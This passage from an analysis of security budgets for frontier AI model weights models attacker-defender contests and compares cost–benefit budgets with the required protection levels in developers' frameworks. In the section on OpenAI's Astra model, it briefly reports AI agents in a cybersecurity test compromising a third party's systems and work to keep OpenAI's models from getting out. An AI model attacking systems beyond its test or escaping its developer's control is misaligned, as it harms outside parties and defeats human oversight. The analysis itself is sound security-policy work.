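Suppose the example developer's 30 percent vulnerability is the chance of theft after the attacker has adjusted to its existing security. In the contest, its existing defences are then worth 0.49*V*, and deterrence requires another 0.51*V*. If the attacker values the weights at $5 billion, the developer should add $2.55 billion, which ends the threat. This is 85 percent of its $3 billion expected loss and leaves a gain of $450 million. The extra spending exceeds the 37 percent limit if the attacker values the weights at between about $2.2 billion and $6.1 billion.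 Above about $7.1 billion, the developer should add nothing.

The contest also assumes that a dollar spent on attack is as effective as a dollar spent on defence. Tools that make each attack dollar twice as effective have the same effect as doubling *V*. A developer that could just afford to deter an attacker with a $5 billion prize would then do best to halve its defence spending to $2.5 billion and accept an even chance of theft. AI that makes attacks cheaper can therefore lower the amount a rational developer spends on defence.

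### Budgets that leave the attacker out

Deterrence works only if the attacker knows how strong the defence is. Developers keep much of their security secret, so the attacker may have to choose its effort without seeing *D*. Each side then does its best against what it expects from the other, and the developer's spending becomes

D = VL²/(L + V)²,

with a chance of theft of V/(L + V). As a share of the loss, this spending is VL/(L + V)², which is never more than 25 percent and reaches that level only when both sides value the weights equally.

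The 25 percent arises because a developer that takes the attacker's effort as given faces the curve A/(A + D). This is one of Gordon and Loeb's power-law curves with β = 1, for which the ceiling is 25 percent. Hausken found the same maximum for a firm facing an attack of fixed size. The firm spends most when the attack is a quarter of the value at stake (allowing for the cost of security), and it spends nothing once the attack is as large as that value, because resisting so large an attack would cost more than it saves.

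Secrecy raises the developer's expected cost in this game. Against an attacker with a $5 billion prize, a developer that moves first and shows its defence spends $5 billion and loses nothing. With hidden budgets, it spends $2.2 billion and has a one-in-three chance of theft, for a total expected cost of $5.6 billion. A developer could announce a strong defence to deter attackers and then cut it, but the announcement stops working once attackers suspect this. Purpose-built facilities and hardware are more convincing because they are hard to cut quietly.

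Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, compared security budgets set by decision theory with those set by game theory. Decision theory, which they found most managers using, treats the hacker's effort as a number to estimate, whereas game theory treats it as the hacker's choice. They concluded that the firm does best when it moves first and the hacker follows. If both move at once, the firm still does better than under decision theory, unless its estimate of the hacker's effort is close to the truth.

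In the contest, a developer that underestimates the attacker's spending can also underestimate the chance of theft. Suppose the attacker's prize is $5 billion, but the developer expects the attacker to spend only $100 million. The developer treats that amount as fixed, spends $900 million on defence, and believes the chance of theft is 10 percent. The attacker sees the weak defence and spends $1.2 billion, which raises the chance of theft to 58 percent.

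Cavusoglu and colleagues also found that the gap shrinks over time if the firm learns from the attacks it observes. In the contest, a developer that bases next year's budget on this year's attack spends about $2.3 billion, which cuts the chance of theft to 33 percent, and its budget hardly changes after that. This is the budget it would reach if it and the attacker chose their spending simultaneously. The developer never discovers that $5 billion would have ended the attacks, because it never sees an attacker give up.

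Learning from attacks is also a poor way to protect weights. A developer that relies on it faces a 58 percent chance in the first year of a theft it can't reverse, and it may not notice the theft or know what the attacker spent.

The simpler method, decision theory, has a practical advantage. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003) acknowledged in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* that game theory needs figures for what attackers gain and lose, which are difficult to estimate, while decision theory needs only the chance of an attack. Neither is easy to estimate for model weights. But a developer can at least ask which kinds of attackers might value its weights at less than half of what it would lose from a theft, since those are the attackers it should deter under the contest model.

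### A state that wants the weights more than the firm does

A leading state may value a frontier model far more than its developer does. The developer counts lost profits, while the state may count an advantage in espionage, cyberattacks or war, and does not need to sell anything. In the last row of the table, the state's prize is $40 billion, four times the developer's loss. The developer's best response is to spend $625 million, and at that level of spending it loses the weights seven times out of eight.

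In the contest, the developer's best defence against such an attacker lowers its total cost by the same amount as it spends on that defence, in this example from $10 billion to $9.4 billion. If it spent ten times as much, it would still face a 60 percent chance of theft and would be worse off than with no defence. The developer's best budget falls by half if the prize doubles.

A low budget can therefore indicate a hopeless position rather than a small risk. A developer that spends 6 percent of its expected loss and one that spends 2 percent to deter a criminal gang completely are both well within the Gordon–Loeb limit, so the percentage alone is not enough to distinguish the two situations.

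Current security looks consistent with this, though that doesn't prove developers reasoned this way. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of December 4 in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. That is roughly where a developer would stop if it wanted to keep out criminals but had decided that defending against states was too expensive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly call security that could withstand a superpower implausible and propose defending against well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders instead.

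The conclusion depends heavily on how the cost of deterrence grows with the prize. In the contest it grows in proportion, so a state with a $40 billion prize gives up only when the developer spends $40 billion. Under Ebel and Mitra's assumptions it grows much more slowly. On the separate curve for states, an attempt starts with a 10 percent chance of success, and each $1 billion the developer spends halves that chance. If a campaign costs the state $50 million, deterring a state with a $40 billion prize costs the developer about $6.3 billion, less than the $9.9 billion it can otherwise expect to lose. The best budget is therefore 64 percent of the expected loss, and at that level nobody steals the weights.

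For the same state and the same loss, one model gives an optimal budget of $0.6 billion and the other $6.3 billion. The models differ in whether they assume that a developer can keep halving the state's chances of success at a constant cost per halving, or that the state can always restore its chances by spending more. Someone who thinks a finished SL5 facility would stop a top-priority operation should lean towards the $6.3 billion budget. The RAND experts who thought that no system could seriously hinder such an operation would presumably prefer the $0.6 billion one.

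Even in Ebel and Mitra's model, deterrence eventually stops being worth the money. On the same figures, deterrence costs as much as the whole loss when the prize is about $500 billion, and the best budget then falls from nearly $10 billion to zero.

Counting the harm to other people also changes the answer. If the total loss from a theft is $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the best spending in the contest against the $40 billion state is $40 billion, which deters it. This is 40 percent of the total loss, slightly above the limit. The developer has no commercial reason to spend anything close to that, since it is four times the developer's own loss.

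### Where displaced attackers go

In these games, a deterred attacker gives up, but a real one may turn to another developer. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, studies a related contest in which attackers also invest in wearing down defences. The model reduces to Gordon–Loeb's if attackers don't respond. Bono argues that when an attacker picks the most promising of several targets, each firm's security works partly by diverting the attacker to the others. The firm's private return on its spending is then higher than the collective return.

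Suppose that two developers have equally good models and a state wants a copy of either. As before, the weights are worth $40 billion to the state and a theft would cost its victim $10 billion. If the state had only one developer to target, that developer would spend $625 million on security. With two developers, the state attacks whichever spends less, so by spending slightly more than the other, a developer avoids an 87.5 percent chance of theft for almost no extra money. The other then has the same reason to outspend it. Each would pay up to about $9.4 billion, or 94 percent of the loss from a theft, to avoid being the target, and the state would still attack one of them.

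The 37 percent limit does not cap this kind of bidding, because the chance of an attack drops suddenly when a developer overtakes its rival. Bono expects the bidding to lead to too much private defence and too little sharing of information about attacks, even though sharing would help every defender. He presents this as an economic argument that goes beyond his formal model.

Developers probably can't rely much on attackers choosing a less protected rival instead. RAND defines even its second-strongest tier of attackers as able to run more than 100 operations a year, so a state that wants frontier weights does not have to choose one company. It may also want several models, if each is better at something. Criminals would more plausibly switch to another firm, because they want money and can usually find an easier way to make it.

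A state facing better defences is more likely to change its methods than its target. Bono argues that better detection can push attackers seeking very large prizes from complex campaigns to simpler ones, but does not make them give up. Money spent on network security may move the attack to another of the 38 vectors RAND lists. Gekker and colleagues mention foreign attempts to obtain AI technology by recruiting insiders and by placing people in remote jobs under false pretences. A developer that measured only network intrusions would greatly overestimate how much its spending had reduced the chance of losing the weights.

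Displacement could also lead to something worse than theft. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a national race to build superintelligence, describes a dilemma for an American project: rivals can keep up if espionage is possible, but may turn to military action if it is not. This is speculative and concerns a government project more than a company, but such an attack would cause a far larger loss than the theft of the weights. Security spending judged only by whether it prevented theft would still appear successful.

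### Can the breach curve include the attacker's response?

Farrow and Szanton, whose review treated the shape of the breach-probability curve S(z, v) as an empirical question, reply that the curve can already include attackers' reactions. If better security makes some attackers give up and others try harder, the curve can show the chance of a breach after they have done so. The firm then needs no separate model of the attacker.

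As mathematics, the reply is right when the developer moves first. It does require a small change of definition. Gordon and Loeb's S is the chance that an attempt succeeds, given that someone makes one, whereas a deterred attacker makes no attempt. The curve therefore has to give the overall chance of theft, with *t* set to 1. In the contest, that curve is

S = 1 − √(D/V).

A developer that knew this curve could put it into the ordinary Gordon–Loeb calculation and get every budget in the table. The curve has the diminishing returns that A3 requires, but it reaches zero at *D* = *V*, which A3 rules out.

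Including the reaction in the curve does not rescue the 37 percent limit, though, because the limit needs a log-convex curve. Another dollar of defence removes a fraction of the remaining risk equal to

1/(2√(VD) − 2D) = 1/(2A),

where *A* is the attacker's best effort. Log-convexity requires this fraction never to rise. At low levels of defence, the attacker responds to more security by spending more, so *A* rises and the fraction falls. The attacker's effort peaks at *D* = *V*/4, when theft has an even chance. Beyond that point the attacker retreats, each further dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk, and the curve is no longer log-convex.

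In this game, log-convexity fails exactly where the defence begins to deter attackers. The limit still holds a little past that point, until the best defence reaches about 0.54*V*, because log-convexity guarantees the limit but isn't necessary for it. Farrow and Szanton's reply means the developer can still compare costs with benefits, but it has to find its own best budget and cannot rely on the limit.

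The curve that includes attackers' reactions is also harder to measure. A developer that hires a team to attack its systems usually gives it a fixed budget, and a fixed budget produces the power-law curve A/(A + D). That curve is log-convex everywhere, so the test results would seem to support the 37 percent limit even where the limit fails.

Suppose an attacker's prize is $5 billion and the developer has spent $2.5 billion on defence. A test team that matched the attacker's effort of about $1 billion would succeed 29 percent of the time, as the attacker would. If the developer doubled its defence, the team's success rate would fall to 17 percent with the same effort, but the real attacker would stop altogether, so the test would understate the benefit of the extra defence. Against a state with a $40 billion prize, the test would overstate the benefit. Doubling the defence from $313 million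 to $625 million would cut a matched team's success rate from 91 to 84 percent, but the state would increase its effort and still succeed 87.5 percent of the time.

Even a perfect estimate would hold only while the model's value to the attacker stayed the same. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on security to deter an attacker who values its current model at that amount. If the next model is worth twice as much to the same attacker, the chance of theft rises from zero to 29 percent, even though the developer's security hasn't changed.

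## Required levels of protection compared with cost–benefit budgets

Leading AI developers publish policies that require a certain level of protection for a model's weights once the model reaches a certain capability. These policies don't derive a budget from an expected loss, and the requirement holds whatever share of that loss the protection costs. This approach appeals most to people who think a theft could be catastrophic, because they have no credible average loss to put into the Gordon–Loeb formula.

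### What the current frameworks require

The rule is clearest in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High threshold needs security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls the model needs.

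OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists some of the company's security controls, including encrypting the weights, requiring more than one person to approve access, and keeping detailed logs. It does not specify a RAND security level, so an outsider cannot tell which attackers OpenAI expects these controls to stop.

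Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its current Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4, and alone it plans protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 standard. It makes the same industry-wide recommendation for models that could automate AI research, but alone it plans ambitious security research and sets no security level.

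Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but it does make some unilateral commitments for models that could automate AI research. If it has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong protections that it has not yet matched.

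Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) comes closest to matching each capability with a RAND security level. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind makes its adoption of these levels depend partly on what other developers do.

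The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It does not prescribe a RAND level either, but developers that sign it must define a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including at least non-state outsiders and their own insiders. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download. This exemption applies the marginal-risk argument of Kapoor and colleagues.

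With a required level of protection, the developer doesn't have to estimate what a theft would cost, but it still has to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, and someone has to decide how much protection each threshold should require. That decision can change without any change in the models. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons risk at that level came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. This is an informal cost–benefit argument without dollar figures.

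### OpenAI applies its rule to Astra

OpenAI's rule had its first serious test in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights and paused work on Astra that did not meet the stricter controls. OpenAI had imposed the rule on itself, and a White House official said the company had told the administration about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

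OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The company wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. As a rough guide, the hypothetical developer earning $12 billion a year in extra profit from its lead would lose up to $460 million if it lost that lead for two weeks.

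Not all of this cost was for protecting weights. The two-week pause followed an incident in which AI agents running a cybersecurity test compromised a third party's systems, and much of the work was meant to stop OpenAI's own models from getting out. Isolated networks help with both problems, so it is hard to say how much of the cost to assign to each.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on August 28, then formally classed Astra as Critical, and released it on September 3. The framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, but OpenAI had paused the work that fell short of its new controls and continued some of the rest. OpenAI also decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. The rule changed what the company did, delaying a valuable model by weeks, but it left OpenAI a good deal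 of discretion.

### The loss that a required level implies

A required level has a price, and anyone who thinks the price is worth paying is making a judgement about the loss, whether or not they state it. The Gordon–Loeb stopping rule can be run backwards to find that loss. In the usual direction, a firm knows *L* and spends until −S_z·L = 1. If the spending is known instead, the same equation gives

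L = 1/(−S_z).

Suppose that a required level of protection costs the example developer $1.5 billion. On its original curve, where each $200 million halves the risk, that spending cuts the chance of theft from 30 percent to 0.166 percent. Another $1 million would then reduce the chance by about 0.00057 percentage points. By meeting the requirement, the developer acts as if a theft would cost about $174 billion ($1 million divided by that reduction), more than 17 times its own estimate of $10 billion.

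The result depends heavily on the curve, as the table shows for the original curve and for the one that separates criminals from states.

| Required spending | Implied loss on the single curve | Implied loss with separate curves for criminals and states |
|---|---|---|
| $676 million | $10 billion | $23 billion |
| $1 billion | $31 billion | $29 billion |
| $1.5 billion | $174 billion | $41 billion |
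| $2 billion | $985 billion | $58 billion |
| $3 billion | $31.5 trillion | $115 billion |

A $3 billion requirement looks absurd on the single curve because it implies a loss of roughly a year of US GDP. On the separate curves, the same requirement implies a loss that many people would find plausible. So a regulator who is told that a standard implies an absurd loss should first ask which attackers the calculation covers.

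The $174 billion figure also depends on whoever set the level having been free to choose any amount. Often a regulator can only impose the standard or leave the developer to its own best budget of $676 million. The standard then costs an extra $824 million and cuts the chance of theft by about 2.7 percentage points, which is worthwhile if a theft would do more than about $30 billion of damage in total. Someone can therefore support the $1.5 billion requirement over no requirement without accepting the $174 billion figure.

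Comparing the implied loss with the harm a developer says it fears is still useful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If the example developer would lose $10 billion, the other $164 billion of the implied loss has to fall on other people. A one-in-three chance that a theft leads to $500 billion of damage would roughly account for that amount. A developer that thinks the chance is nearer 1 in 100 has either set the level of protection too high or chosen it for some other reason.

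### Finding inconsistent decisions

Implied losses are most useful for comparing decisions, because two decisions can contradict each other even if nobody knows the true loss. Suppose a developer pays $50 million for a measure that lowers the chance of theft by 0.05 percentage points, which makes sense only if a theft would cost at least $100 billion. The same developer turns down a $30 million programme to monitor staff with access to the weights, which would lower the chance by 0.3 points. Turning it down makes sense only if a theft would cost less than $10 billion. Both measures protect the same weights, so one of the decisions must be wrong. Buying the monitoring instead would save $20 million and leave the weights safer.

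The same check works across companies. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models and both face the example developer's original curve. The first has to spend $1.5 billion and the second spends $600 million, which implies that a theft would cause a loss of $174 billion at the first and $7.7 billion at the second. The chance that a thief gets at least one of the models is about 3.9 percent, and nearly all of that comes from the second developer. If each spent $1.05 billion instead, total spending would be the same and the chance would fall to about 1.6 percent. A common standard would therefore reduce the risk of theft more here than a very high standard at one firm.

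Definitions of severe harm can also conflict. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a ratio of $20 million per death. The *Preparedness Framework* uses "thousands" of people killed or gravely injured and "hundreds of billions" of dollars of damage. If those ranges start at 1,000 people and $100 billion, the ratio is $100 million per person. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and it doesn't present either pair of thresholds as an exchange rate. But someone using them to decide how much security a model needs would have to choose one pair.

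### Wasted money and slower research

A required level of protection can waste money. If a theft would harm only the example developer, the $1.5 billion requirement leaves it $552 million worse off than its own best budget does, because the extra $824 million of security saves it only $272 million.

The answer depends on the harm to other people. If that harm is $90 billion, as in the earlier example, the best budget for society is $1.34 billion. Requiring $1.5 billion is too much, but the mistake costs society only about $37 million, while leaving the developer to set its own budget costs about $1.9 billion. When the external loss is large, a standard that is somewhat too strict costs society much less than no standard, at least while the developer can buy the extra security gradually. An unnecessary $10 billion facility would be a much more expensive mistake.

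Companies worry more that security measures will slow research than about their purchase price. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, says that restricting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and that dividing up information puts fewer people on each research problem. When he wrote this, no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor, so a measure that halved the speed of a company's research would be untenable, though most measures slow research far less than that.

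Brundage replies that developers should protect the weights specifically. Ideas about algorithms are hard to contain because people remember them when they change jobs. But a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and almost nobody needs direct access to the file, even for research. A developer can let its staff query and adjust the model through a controlled interface while making it very hard to move the file out of the data centre.

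Brundage also argues that developers need not pay for everything separately. Governments could help fund confidential computing (hardware that protects data while a chip is using it) and publish well-tested designs for secure interfaces. In the Gordon–Loeb model, such support would make each dollar a developer spends on security more productive. If shared research cut the example developer's cost per halving from $200 million to $100 million, the developer could reach the same 0.166 percent chance of theft for $750 million.

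Sharing costs does not remove the competitive problem that Anthropic gives as its reason for no longer promising to meet the highest levels alone. If a careful developer stops to improve its security while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. This is a reasonable argument for common rules, but a less convincing reason for a developer with a comfortable lead to do less. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it makes an exception for that case.

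Governments have imposed common security rules on other industries. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, whose founders believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. They also warn that overly strict rules for AI could limit innovation, keep small firms out and weaken American competitiveness. Their main remedy is proportionality, or matching requirements to each firm's risk and capacity. A capability threshold already partly does this, since a small firm with a weak model never reaches it.

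### Firms that stop at the minimum

A required level of protection can also produce compliance without much security. A developer that has to install a list of controls may install only those, even where an attacker has found a way around them. Anthropic stopped specifying lists of controls for future models because it found them "overly rigid". It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about its risks, and which attackers that argument should cover. This requirement is harder to meet through superficial compliance, but it is also harder to check, and Anthropic would eventually like third parties to judge whether such arguments are adequate.

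Even when the required controls work, a firm may have no reason to go beyond them. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kanai and Matsuura, studies this problem with a version of the Gordon–Loeb model. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) is introducing security ratings of three, four and five stars for companies in supply chains. Firms can declare three stars themselves, while four stars require certification by an outside body. Five stars are for areas such as defence and critical infrastructure.

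In the model, a rating pays in two ways. It puts off some attackers, who can see it in a public register, and it brings in business from customers who insist on it. The firm chooses *z* to maximise

reduction in expected loss + profit from extra business − z.

The extra business grows with the share of the market that has adopted the ratings. Each rating has a minimum cost, which Kanai and Matsuura assume is more than the firm would otherwise spend on security. A firm that wants a rating therefore spends exactly the minimum for it.

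The simulated firm has an expected loss of 250,000 units of money and would spend about 38,700 on security if there were no ratings. A three-star rating costs 60,000, four stars cost 75,000 and five cost 105,000. The firm pays for three stars once about 11 percent of the market has adopted the system, four at about 66 percent and five at about 98 percent. The five-star budget is 42 percent of the expected loss, which is above the Gordon–Loeb limit, but it is still rational because revenue from new customers covers the difference.

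Kanai and Matsuura then lower the price of three stars to 50,000 to encourage firms to join. Firms join earlier but never move up to four stars, however widely the market adopts the system. The cheap rating already gives them most of the business, and moving up has become more expensive by comparison. Kanai and Matsuura call this the "checkbox compliance trap".

In this example, with full adoption, the firm's net benefit from three stars exceeds its net benefit from five by only about 70 units out of 295,000, so a slightly larger market for five-star firms would reverse the result. The trap is more robust if the lower price comes from a subsidy, because the firm then keeps the full protection of three stars and pays less for it. A government could avoid the problem in this model by paying the same subsidy to firms at every level, which would leave the gaps between levels unchanged. The numbers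 are illustrative, and the ratings are too new for anyone to have tested the model on real firms.

The mechanism seems likely to apply to model weights. Most customers of an AI company care about the model's ability, its price and the safety of their own data, and few would pay more to have the weights protected from a foreign intelligence service. So a developer required to reach SL3 would have little commercial reason to go on to SL4. Kanai and Matsuura expect legal penalties to have the same weakness, since a fine for missing the minimum gives a firm no reason to exceed it. Restricting some government contracts to developers with stronger security would help, and so would raising the minimum as models improve.

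They also mention that skilled attackers may infer from the highest rating that a firm has something worth stealing. This possibility matters more for AI developers than for most Japanese suppliers. A developer that announces that its new model needs its strictest protection gives a foreign intelligence service much the same information.

### Choosing protections once the level is fixed

A developer that has to reach a given level of protection still has to decide how, and the cost–benefit method works well for this without estimating the loss. The aim is to meet the requirement at the lowest cost, so the developer should compare protections by how much risk each removes per dollar. OpenAI describes something like this when it says its security programme uses a risk-based approach to allocate resources.

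A developer can have many protections to choose from. The ASL-3 security plans on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) contain 17 groups of measures, including multi-person approval for access to the weights and decoy files of fake weights. To use invented figures, suppose the example developer must cut its chance of theft from 30 percent to 3 percent or less and can choose among four protections that fail independently.

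| Protection | Cost | Share of remaining risk removed | Halvings of the risk per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people for access | $40 million | 50% | 2.5 |
| Limits on data leaving the network | $60 million | 60% | 2.2 |
| Closer monitoring of staff | $100 million | 40% | 0.7 |
| Encryption while the model is running | $300 million | 70% | 0.6 |

The first three protections cost $200 million and bring the chance to 3.6 percent, just short of the requirement. Adding the fourth, encryption, would meet it and bring the total to $500 million. But with encryption, the developer no longer needs the closer monitoring, and the other three protections bring the chance to 1.8 percent for $400 million. The ranking is a good starting point, but when protections come in large pieces, the developer should also check which combination is cheapest.

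A regulator can use the same figures to estimate the cost of a stricter standard. Meeting a 4 percent requirement would cost the developer $200 million. Tightening it to 3 percent would cost another $200 million and in practice lower the chance of theft by 1.8 percentage points, which is worthwhile if a theft would do at least $11 billion of damage. The example developer, with $10 billion at stake, would not choose the stricter standard, but a regulator who also expected even $2 billion of harm to other people would.
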